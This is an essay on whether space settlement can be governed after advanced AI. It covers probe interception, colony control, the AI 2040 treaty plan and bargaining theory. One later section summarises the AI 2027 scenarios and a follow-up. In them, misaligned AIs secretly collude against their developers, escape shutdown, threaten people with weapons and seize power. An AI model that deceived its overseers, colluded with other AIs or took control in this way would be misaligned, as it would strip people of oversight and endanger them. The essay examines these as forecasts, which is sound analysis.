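A pursuer must find a probe to destroy it in flight. A 20-kilogram probe coasting between the stars with its engine off would be hard to find because it would be small, cold and dark. It could also change course. If it gained one kilometre per second of sideways speed, after ten years it would be more than 300 million kilometres off its old path, about twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Stone suggests that probes might vary their paths at random, carry reflective shields against lasers, and drop debris behind them to wreck anything that followed.

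An interceptor that found the probe could destroy it just by hitting it. If one flew at 0.5c and the other at 0.1c, each gram that struck would release about as much energy as two thousand tonnes of TNT.

It would be easier to go to the destination and wait than to chase the probe, but the sender may keep the destination secret or send probes to several stars. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, suggest that a power could prevent escapes by expanding everywhere first, leaving fugitives nowhere unclaimed to go. Heller lists ten bright star systems within 17 light-years, so occupying the nearest refuges would take only a modest fleet. But a government that wanted to postpone settlement until everyone had agreed on rules would itself have to begin settling space.

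The escaping probe is easiest to spot when it slows down. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, summarising an analysis by AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares the exhaust of a braking invasion fleet to a giant beacon. A probe of a few kilograms would be much fainter, but anyone already at its destination star would know roughly where to look.

The pursuer also has to brake if it wants to hold the star. A reader of Centauri Dreams noted that getting to a star faster isn't worth much if the spacecraft can't slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's judgement that braking fuel makes invasion ships much less efficient to send than projectiles, which don't need to brake. A government that only wanted to destroy a new colony could therefore use lighter, faster craft than it would need to replace it.

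### Attack and defence between stars

A pursuer that arrives second may still win if the colony is too young to defend itself. Stone thinks a probe's builders will probably have only a few years at the star before rivals arrive, too little time to set up clouds of protective debris or other advanced defences. Fighting between individual spacecraft would strongly favour the attacker. He guesses this stage lasts about 20 years, until the colony has a primitive Dyson swarm.

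If the colony stays vulnerable for a time W after the first probe lands, a pursuer can afford to leave later:

T < d × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) + W

For a probe at 0.5c and a pursuer at 0.8c, Stone's 20 years would raise the longest delay from about 3 years to 23. Twenty years is probably too long. If the colony's industry doubled every eight months, it would grow about 180-fold in its first five years, while the pursuer would have only what it carried. A W of a few years seems more likely if the pursuer is another small probe. W could be longer against a heavy bombardment, since a young colony would have all its machines in a few places.

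Once both sides have swarms, Stone expects defence to have the advantage. He estimates that a defender needs about a fifth of its swarm's output, and perhaps only a twentieth, to hold off an attacker that uses its swarm's full output. A debris field around the star would absorb the first shots, and those impacts would alert the defender to the rest. The defender could move its collectors or replace them using nearby material. An attacker 100 light-years away would plan with century-old information and, after its weapons struck, wait a century to learn whether they had worked. It would also have to occupy the system, or survivors could return and rebuild.

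Sandberg adds that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. An invader that wanted those resources would therefore lose by attacking, but a new colony couldn't make this threat.

Millidge also finds that defence wins, but his analysis is about mature civilisations in different galaxies. Between nearby stars, the defender has much less warning. Light from the launch arrives d × (1/v − 1) years before the missile, where d is the distance in light-years and v is the missile's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The same limit applies to a chase. For a missile travelling at 0.9c from a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, Wiblin puts the warning at up to 250,000 years. From the nearest star, the same missile would give less than six months' warning, and one at 0.99c would give 16 days.

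A laser gives no warning, but it can hit only targets whose future position the attacker can predict. Wiblin's safest defenders live in billions of habitats that move at random. A new colony on a few asteroids would be far easier to aim at. An actor with most of the Sun's energy might burn such a colony from home, though it would need enormous mirrors and very accurate aim. This is the best case for Stone's second actor, because that actor would not have to catch the probe.

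Others doubt that defence would keep the peace even later. *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence will not work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Wiblin's own account partly allows for this, because spreading out into moving habitats wastes some energy compared with a Dyson swarm, and a colony that chose the most efficient layout would be easier to destroy.

A government at home could probably still remove the colony in the first few years after a landing, but would have much less chance after a few decades. To act in those first years, it would need to have sent weapons before it knew whether the landing had succeeded, since the news alone takes over four years to arrive. It would also need to be willing to destroy a settlement that had harmed nobody.

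### Whether home can rule a colony

The government at home might also have sent the colony itself, and hope to keep ruling it. Kevin Kohler argues that the distances between stars make this impossible in the long run, and a cautious version of the claim allows for control of the closest handful of stars at most. If a colony breaks a law, the news takes d years to reach home. A force that leaves at once at speed v needs another d/v years to get there, so the response takes

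d × (1 + 1/v)

If a force leaves the Solar System at 0.5c as soon as light from a new colony arrives, it would reach the colony almost 13 years after its founding at the nearest star, 75 years after at 25 light-years, and 3,000 years after at 1,000 light-years. If the colony at the nearest star doubled its industry every year, that industry would be several thousand times larger by the time the force arrived.

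Slow communication alone doesn't stop a government from ruling distant territory. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* points out that for much of history, authority moved only as fast as a person on foot. But rulers then could send soldiers after the messenger, and a rebellious province usually could not outgrow the capital before the soldiers arrived. A colony founded by a self-replicating probe, by contrast, can make everything it needs, including weapons.

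Sending officials along would not solve the problem. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagines a governor and a garrison posted to a system 25 light-years away. They would probably never come home, and reinforcements would take generations to arrive, so the reader asks why they should keep obeying a distant government. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that neighbouring colonies would likewise have little reason to punish offenders, because they would rather strengthen their own defences than spend resources on a distant war. It concludes that enforcement would have to travel aboard the probes.

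Stone recalls the political scientist Daniel Deudney arguing that even a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because its culture would diverge and Earth could not control what it did. Radio signals reach Mars in at most 22 minutes, so this argument depends more on self-sufficiency than on delay. It probably goes too far, because an army could reach Mars within months and an actor that held most of the Sun's energy could threaten the colony directly. A colony at another star would be self-sufficient and also years away from any force sent against it.

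A government that can't rule colonies might prefer not to found any. It could instead send machines to mine other systems and ship the material home, where the government would control it directly. This would be slow or wasteful. Hydrogen sent from the nearest star at 0.1c would take over 42 years to arrive, and launching it would use about 70 percent of the energy it could later release by fusion, not counting the energy needed to slow it down. At 0.01c, launching it would use less than 1 percent, but the trip would take 425 years.

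The mining machines would also have to copy themselves, refrain from settling and stay loyal for centuries without supervision. A government that could build such machines could also build the loyal settlers Bostrom proposes, and would have little reason to ship anything home. Even if that government chose not to settle, a rival might be content to found a colony it could never govern.

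## A treaty between the United States and China: the AI 2040 scenario

A government that wants to control the settlement of space may be unable to catch the first fast probe or rule the colony it founds. It could avoid both problems by reaching an agreement with its rivals before anyone can launch. The most detailed plan for this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI. They delay superintelligence until 2040, and delegates then negotiate how to divide space before anyone settles it.

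*AI 2040* describes what its authors want to happen. They assume that the American government makes good decisions and try to predict how everyone else would respond. One of them, Larsen (2026), wrote in *Plan A* the next day that the group was still very uncertain about the best strategy and wanted to see competing plans worked out in the same detail.

### From a deal on chips to a handover

By the late 2020s in the scenario, American leaders think AI is moving too fast but fear that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone, so they propose joint rules. Astral Codex Ten explains that China might accept because its leaders have similar fears and, since they are losing the race, would welcome an enforced tie.

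Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It starts with AI chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. The two governments tell these factories to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do. The governments also look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the governments should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 percent of the chips in use.

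The owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can check what the chips are doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for these checks would take a year or two to develop.

From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it at the same rate in both countries. Existing companies still train and sell AI, but they have to publish their research, and dozens of other companies catch up with them. Other countries have no real vote on the rules, but follow them in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

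In the mid-2030s, the ceiling on AI capability stops rising at about the level of the most brilliant humans. Such AI can do most office work, and only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The American government pays everyone a dividend tied to the production of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

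The deal also limits growth, so that neither economy ends up nine times as large as the other. The governments allow AI-assisted growth only in special economic zones that all sides monitor, and they negotiate limits on the number of robots. Even so, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement. That is about 70 percent a year, or one doubling every 16 months.

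Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably wants what its makers intended, the governments give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of starting a war or staging a coup. Human leaders still decide ordinary policy. Soon afterwards the AI starts building superintelligence, though Astral Codex Ten says this timing is only for the sake of the story. If the AI asked for until 2100 to make sure superintelligence was safe, it should get that time.

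### Why the plan has its own clock

AI 2040 could have proposed a much longer delay but doesn't, mainly because its authors expect the deal to fall apart eventually. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which limited nuclear weapons for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If these are good precedents, the United States and China have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

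The hidden chips also limit how long the deal can last. The AI Futures Project assumes that each side cheats as much as it can and secretly trains military AI on the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss. It calculates that this secret training would take more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

A rough calculation shows what this estimate depends on. For every hidden chip, there are about 66 in the open. If better algorithms double what a chip can do every D years, the hidden chips match what all the visible ones could do at the start after

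t = D × log₂(98.5 / 1.5) ≈ 6D

That takes three years if algorithmic efficiency doubles every six months, and twelve years if it doubles every two years. Reaching that level wouldn't by itself give the project a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world also improves. If the number of licensed chips doubled every year, licensed chips would outnumber hidden ones by about 67,000 to one after ten years. But the hidden project could ignore the capability ceiling, so it might still reach superintelligence first.

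The 98.5 percent figure could also be optimistic. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) shows how restricted Nvidia chips reach China despite American export controls, through universities, middlemen in Southeast Asia and a $4.6 billion importer with a complicated ownership structure. The manufacturer's records for a smuggled chip lead to the wrong buyer. Under a treaty, China would have to help find these chips, but it would also have a reason to keep quiet about some of them.

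Finding a chip doesn't show what it is used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who both worked on *AI 2040*, consider a milder slowdown in which companies report what share of their computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. They admit that the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If a country could misreport 6 percent of its computing, it would gain four times as much as from the chips its rival never found.

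Better technology makes all of this harder, because once anyone can train a dangerous AI on the computers of an ordinary university department, inspectors can't find every machine that matters. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a method that efficient and wants the law to stop them from publishing it. In *AI 2040*, researchers have to publish everything, so a secret project could use each new idea without having to discover it. Another commenter replies that secrecy would be no safer, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could secretly use it, and each would have to trust the other not to.

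It is unclear how soon such a discovery might come. A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps in AI design that need far less computing power have been rare, and asks why the plan would make them more common. One contributor to the scenario would rather cut the chip supply than suppress better algorithms, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

### What happens to the interval

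In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. If the first probe takes another 10 to 20 years to launch, it leaves between 2040 and 2050. Governments would have to create an authority over space during those 10 to 20 years, while AI was transforming their economies and armies.

Under the deal, the interval starts around 2035, five years before superintelligence, because AI that does most office work and helps the economy grow by 70 percent a year is already transformative. An interval of 10 to 20 years puts the first launch between 2045 and 2055. By 2035 the two governments have been inspecting each other's data centres for several years, so they don't have to build trust from nothing. They have 16 to 26 years between their first agreement and the first launch.

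The delay matters most if the interval is short. With an interval of two to five years, a probe would leave between 2032 and 2035 without the deal, far too soon for anyone to set up a world authority by consent. With the deal, the probe would leave between 2037 and 2040, eight to eleven years after the deal is made. This is still before the handover, so the deal would need rules on launches from early on.

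Inspectors would have to enforce those rules, because by 2040 a shortage of energy wouldn't prevent a launch. If the energy supply grew 200-fold along with output, launching Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probe at half the speed of light would take about a day and a half of the world's supply. But the builder would also need a replicator and a launcher. Designing them quickly would take a great deal of AI research, which runs in data centres that the other side audits, and building them would take advanced industry, which the deal confines to monitored zones. The inspections that slow down AI would therefore also make a secret launch much harder.

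If the deal collapsed, there could be less time before the first launch than if nobody had signed it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous, because the world would by then have far more chips. Someone who already thinks an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone loses little by taking this risk. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, and thinks a shortage of computing would otherwise have kept the race slow, could lose a lot. A race that began in 2038, with a huge industry already in place, might lead to a launch within a few years.

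The AI Futures Project's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side keeps the ability to destroy the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. Hendrycks pointed out that this resembles the deterrence by sabotage he and his colleagues had proposed. The threat gives both governments a reason to stay in the deal, since a country that left would soon have few chips to race with. But it would do little to stop a country from launching a probe it had already built.

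### Dividing space before anyone settles it

The scenario's main text stops before space settlement. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors moved that part into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. After superintelligence arrives, delegates with AI advisers negotiate a treaty on who gets what.

Everyone alive receives a claim on space resources. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario describes the claims as tickets, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything humans can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of their fastest probes, so each person would get a little under half a galaxy. Owners can trade these claims for property on Earth or sell them to people who want more of the universe. Universal rights, including bans on slavery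 and torture, apply regardless of who owns the territory.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical essay, describes further ideas. The treaty could distribute 10 percent of the resources at once, another 10 percent after a century, another after a millennium, and so on. People might have to wait before selling their claims. Another 10 percent could go to people who had behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the concern that if everyone expects bargaining power to decide the shares, they will spend the intelligence explosion trying to gain power instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. This is a strong reason to agree early on a method for dividing the resources, even if the exact shares are decided later.

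Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the Americas before they had maps of them. *Carving up the future* points out that they finished negotiating the treaty within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. But the treaty bound only those two countries. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the line and founded their own colonies on both continents. An American-Chinese division of space would have the same weakness if other countries learned to build probes, which is one reason the plan gives them a share.

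Dividing the resources in stages would also require an authority that lasts a very long time. If the gaps between stages kept growing tenfold, the last tenth would have no owner for about ten billion years. By then, cosmic expansion would have carried most of the galaxies now within reach out of it, unless somebody had already sent probes to hold them for their future owners. Those probes would have to keep squatters away and remain loyal to an owner nobody had yet chosen. (The supplement mentions that every probe might carry an AI to enforce property rights.)

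### Whether this would be a singleton

The scenario has no singleton between 2029 and 2040, because Bostrom's definition requires a single agency at the top. The United States and China keep separate governments and armies, and either can leave the treaty. They also threaten to destroy each other's data centres, which they would not need to do under a single agency.

The handover in 2040 comes much closer to a singleton. Whoever controls the nuclear weapons, and can stop any coup or war, can prevent most threats to the existing order. Human leaders could still make every ordinary decision under a singleton, since a singleton in Bostrom's sense might enforce only a few background conditions. The later treaty also allocates territory, one of the powers Bostrom mentions.

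But the AI in charge may not be a single agency. Astral Codex Ten expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals do so, and expects the AIs to settle their conflicts by bargaining. Two AIs that each control one country's missiles could still be rivals. They would form a singleton only if their agreement bound both and neither could later leave it.

Suppose in 2045 the Chinese government changes its mind and wants to send a probe to a star that belongs to someone else. If the AI that controls China's weapons and launchers refuses, there is a singleton. If only the American AI objects, there is still just a treaty, and China will weigh the chance of punishment as it would under any other treaty. *AI 2040* seems to aim for the first outcome, but the handover alone would not secure it. Each government would also have to instruct its AI to put the agreement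 above the government's later orders, and accept proof that the other government had done the same.

If they succeeded, the plan would meet the deadline. A singleton would exist from about 2040, and the first launch would come between 2045 and 2055 if the interval lasted 10 to 20 years from 2035. This singleton would also be less frightening than one created by conquest, since nobody would have to win a war. But it would be just as permanent, so mistakes in the division would be very hard to undo.

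### Permanent inequality

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that the division would make today's inequality permanent. If people can sell galaxies for property on Earth, those who are rich when superintelligence arrives will end up with most of the universe. The essay also argues that the sellers' loss would be far more serious than having fewer luxuries. A thousand galaxies can support roughly a thousand times as many years of life and thought as one, so somebody who sells a claim gives up most of their possible lifespan.

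The essay compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. To prevent this, the essay would ban the sale of claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. It also suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell to a later contest or civic process. The first allocation would cover about one part in 2,500 of the Milky Way's disc by area.

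A reader of the essay objects that people could copy themselves to win a larger share in later contests. The author would count all copies of a person as one. That might work for exact copies, but it would be hard to apply to children raised or designed to share their parents' views.

A commenter on the scenario doubts that the rich could buy everything. If everyone on Earth suddenly owned a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, the commenter argues, all the money in the world might not persuade more than a small minority to sell. This is reasonable as long as people understand what they own. Owners of the Russian vouchers sold them cheaply because they were poor and unsure what the vouchers were worth, and people with large dividends and superintelligent advisers would be neither. But some would still sell early, and a waiting period would protect them with little burden on anyone else.

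### Dictators, fanatics and rules nobody can check

The plan leaves China's rulers in charge of Chinese policy, so it could give a dictatorship part of the universe forever. Individual claims reduce this danger but don't remove it, since a government can pressure its citizens or change its property laws. *how to make the future better* warns that democracies could also become autocratic once their governments no longer need human workers or soldiers.

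Readers of the scenario raised a similar worry about religious and secular fanatics. One defender of the plan answered that the alternative is a fight over whose values win, and that agreeing to tolerate each other ended many religious wars. He also expected even dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years, probably within a few hundred.

Another reader answered that AI could prevent this. Once somebody can tell an AI to keep them faithful to a creed, others may do the same to show their loyalty, and the practice could spread without anybody planning it. The defender thought only a small share of settlers would choose this, and suggested a rule that nobody may bind themselves forever without some awareness of what they are giving up. The argument applies more strongly to dictators. In the past their regimes changed when they died or their soldiers refused orders,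 but a ruler with loyal AI might never face either problem. A right to leave would help people more than a rule about beliefs, if someone outside could enforce it.

Enforcement is difficult even for the plan's most basic rules. Forethought imagines a trade in which a settler in the Andromeda galaxy promises to run digital copies of someone on Earth. From a distance, the settler's computers might look the same whether they ran the copies or something else. A ban on torture has the same problem, because the victims could be digital minds in a computer that outsiders could not inspect. News of a violation in Andromeda would also take more than two million years to reach Earth.

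It's also unclear exactly what the ban covers. According to the supplement, superintelligence may need to think for some time about what counts as torture or slavery. A commenter asked why, if AI can settle such questions, the delegates don't have it work out what an ideal future looks like before they negotiate. A co-author agreed that the AIs might be able to answer nearly everything, and said the epilogue was meant as a concrete example of what they might decide. He conceded that AI might not become that good at philosophy by default. The plan relies on people making progress on the problem during many years with AI of about human ability.

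### Whether property would survive

All this assumes that people will still own property. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. Property rights depend on courts, police and governments, and a superintelligence that could replace them would not need to honour anyone's shares.

A reply to *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that nobody will own anything if AI ends up with goals of its own, and that an AI that cared about humanity as a whole might redistribute all wealth. But companies are instead training AI to follow a written specification, and AI that keeps following it might well respect existing law, including property law.

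For a treaty, the survival of the new agreement matters more than the survival of old property rights. The property claims in *AI 2040* are negotiated after superintelligence exists, and the AIs that would enforce them helped to write them. This makes the claims more secure than a share certificate from 2026, but only if those AIs remain aligned.

### A halt or a federation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, proposes stopping AI development instead of managing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Any group of chips more powerful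 than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered, monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It would last until people could develop AI safely.

MIRI's draft does more than *AI 2040* to postpone the first launch, because the interval can't start while the halt lasts. If the halt lasted 40 years, governments would have that long to agree on rules for space without AI changing the balance of power between them. The draft is about AI and doesn't divide up space, so governments would have to use the time to do that themselves. The treaty would also have to last much longer than most arms control treaties have.

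*AI 2040* includes an alternative called Plan S, a shutdown that allows chip factories to keep growing slowly. A commenter on the scenario points out that if chips keep improving during a shutdown, AI will advance much faster when the shutdown ends, and suggests cutting the number of chips and banning research on better ones. That would slow a later race, but it would also make a small hidden stock of chips more powerful compared with everyone else's, so inspectors would have to be even more thorough.

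A world federation would go further than either treaty. Its member countries would keep their own laws and leaders, but a common government would control major weapons and decide who could launch interstellar probes. Unlike the arrangement in *AI 2040* before the handover, the federation would be a singleton once it could enforce these powers. People could vote its leaders out, which would ease some of the fear of a permanent dictatorship if the elections remained genuine.

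The difficulty is getting countries to join. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed partly because the United States wanted inspections to start before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. A country leading in AI or space launch would also have to decide when to give up its lead.

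Federations have formed quickly when their members already had close ties. The American constitution took effect less than two years after delegates wrote it, but the thirteen states already shared a language and a weak common government, and had recently fought a war together. European countries have been integrating since the early 1950s and still have separate armies. If the interval lasts 10 to 20 years and governments don't start federating until it begins, a world federation would probably come too late. A deal on chips would give governments more time to form one.

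### Where diplomacy stands

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids the simplest way of dividing space, because it bans territorial claims, including those based on use or occupation. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that until recently, most people read this as a ban on private ownership too, because private property needs a state to guarantee it. A new treaty that gave each person half a galaxy would be hard to reconcile with that reading, so governments would have to amend or replace the 1967 treaty, or leave it with a year's notice.

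The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further and made the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. This gave countries without space programmes a basis for claiming a share of the proceeds. Neither the United States nor China has joined it.

The United Nations committee on outer space is discussing a much smaller question, which is what rules should govern the use of space resources. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that an extra meeting on 24 September 2026 was the first of six planned. The committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it is unlikely to agree on how to divide the galaxy within a few decades.

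The United States and China could move faster on their own, but they have very different positions in space. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in regular use, and how this could affect a bargain between the two countries. With such a lead, the United States would have little reason to accept an equal division of space, but it might trade part of its advantage for limits on China's industry on Earth, which could grow faster than its own.

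The two governments have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *AI 2040* requires a verified deal covering every large stock of chips by 2029, so the two countries would have about three years to go from general statements to letting each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres.

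The two governments seem to agree that humans should keep control of AI, which would conflict with the plan's last step. According to China's account of the Shenzhen talks, AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026), though no written statement from the talks included this. Such a rule would be sensible while nobody can be sure that AI is aligned. But the AI in *AI 2040* prevents a war or a coup by refusing human orders to use nuclear weapons, so both governments would eventually have to give up that kind of control.

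## A bargain between rival AI systems: the AI 2027 scenario

The treaty in *AI 2040* takes years because governments that distrust each other have to negotiate it and then inspect each other's data centres. Superintelligent AIs might reach a deal much faster, and might make it binding by building a new AI to enforce it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe such a bargain in both endings of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. They present the scenario as a forecast and recommend neither ending.

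### What each side gets

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds a more capable successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves it. In 2028, Agent-5 and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, agree to support each other against the humans. Both then persuade their governments to build new weapons. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace deal in which each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Officially, Consensus-1 wants everyone to flourish, but it has inherited the goals of the AIs that designed it. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030 and spreads through the solar system.

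In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and develops aligned AIs. The best of these, Safer-4, is superintelligent by April 2028. In July, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China, and asks for an offer. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of the resources. The two AIs write a decoy peace treaty for the public and design Consensus-1 to enforce both deals.

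Kokotajlo and colleagues give no exact shares, but Veld (2026) does in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up in which Agent-4 escapes before anyone can shut it down. Agent-4 and a misaligned Chinese AI, Deep-2, threaten the world with drones and biological weapons. They then settle with Elara-3, an aligned American AI.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's follow-up |
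|---|---|---|---|
| AIs reach a deal | 2028 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| Division | A mix of both AIs' goals; nothing for humans | Most of space to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 | 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4, 25% to Elara-3 and its human allies |
| Consensus-1 takes over | 2029 | Over several months from August 2028 | By the end of 2028 |
| Expansion into space | From 2030; by 2035, trillions of tons of material orbit the Sun as satellites | About 2030 | In the decades after 2029 |

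The slowdown ending also includes a bloodless coup in China around 2030 and a world government under American control. People then settle the solar system and prepare to go beyond it.

None of the three stories gives a date for the first interstellar launch, but in each the AIs agree on an enforcer before it happens. That order is weak evidence, because nobody in these stories tries to launch a probe before the deal.

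### How the forecasts have changed

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, report that in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, and that by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030.

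The forecasts have since shortened again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortens the forecasts slightly more, assuming that only technical difficulty slows AI down. It estimates that progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the bargain of July 2028 would come between late 2028 and the end of 2029. This delay would start the interval later without changing its length.

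### Why rational rivals might still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, proves this under fairly weak assumptions. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 in total, A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Then A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between

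p − c_A and p + c_B

In Fearon's example, two sides with an equal chance of winning can fight over $100 at a cost of $20 each. Each expects $30 from fighting, so any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better for both than war.

According to Fearon, private information is one thing that can stop rational leaders from finding such a split. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan's leaders knew much more about their own army than the Russians did, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. An AI with a secret weapon would have the same difficulty convincing a rival of its strength.

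Another possible reason is that the stakes are indivisible. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Space should be easy to divide, since it contains billions of galaxies, but supremacy is harder because only one agency can be at the top. A side that wants to prevent torture everywhere also loses something it cares about in every galaxy it gives up.

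The remaining reason is the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

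### A worked example

Suppose two AIs, A and B, are bargaining over the cosmic commons. A would win a war with probability 0.6 now, and with probability 0.9 next year because its industry is growing faster. Each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting.

If B fights now, it expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it waits, A will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war next year and will accept nothing less in peace. B would then get at most 0.2, so it fights now.

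A expects only 0.5 from the war, and the fighting would destroy 0.2 of the total. Both sides would do better with a split of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. A might offer this split sincerely, but B knows that next year A would be strong enough to demand more.

In this simple model, B prefers war now to any peace it could get later whenever

p₂ − p₁ > c_A + c_B

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning now and p₂ is its chance next year. A's chance rises by 0.3, more than the total loss from war, 0.2. Transformative AI could make such sudden changes common, since a short head start matters much more when industry doubles every month. A could try to compensate B in advance with chips or factories, but almost all of the value is in stars that nobody can reach yet.

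B might also be able to avoid both war and a worse bargain by launching probes this year that A won't be able to catch. Suppose B expects a hurried launch to waste 0.15 of the total, leaving 0.25 for B and 0.6 for A. Even if B's leaders refuse to start a war, they will launch, because 0.25 is more than the 0.2 they could get by waiting. Like a war, a launch lets B use its present position before it gets worse.

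| What happens | A gets | B gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B launches now | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Both wait and bargain next year | At least 0.8 | At most 0.2 | 0 |
| A trusted enforcer guarantees a split now | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |

A joint enforcer solves the problem if both sides trust it and neither can defeat it. Next year A could still beat B, but it would also have to beat the enforcer, so it would gain nothing by breaking the deal. B would have no reason to fight or launch early. Any split that gives B between 0.3 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off than a war now.

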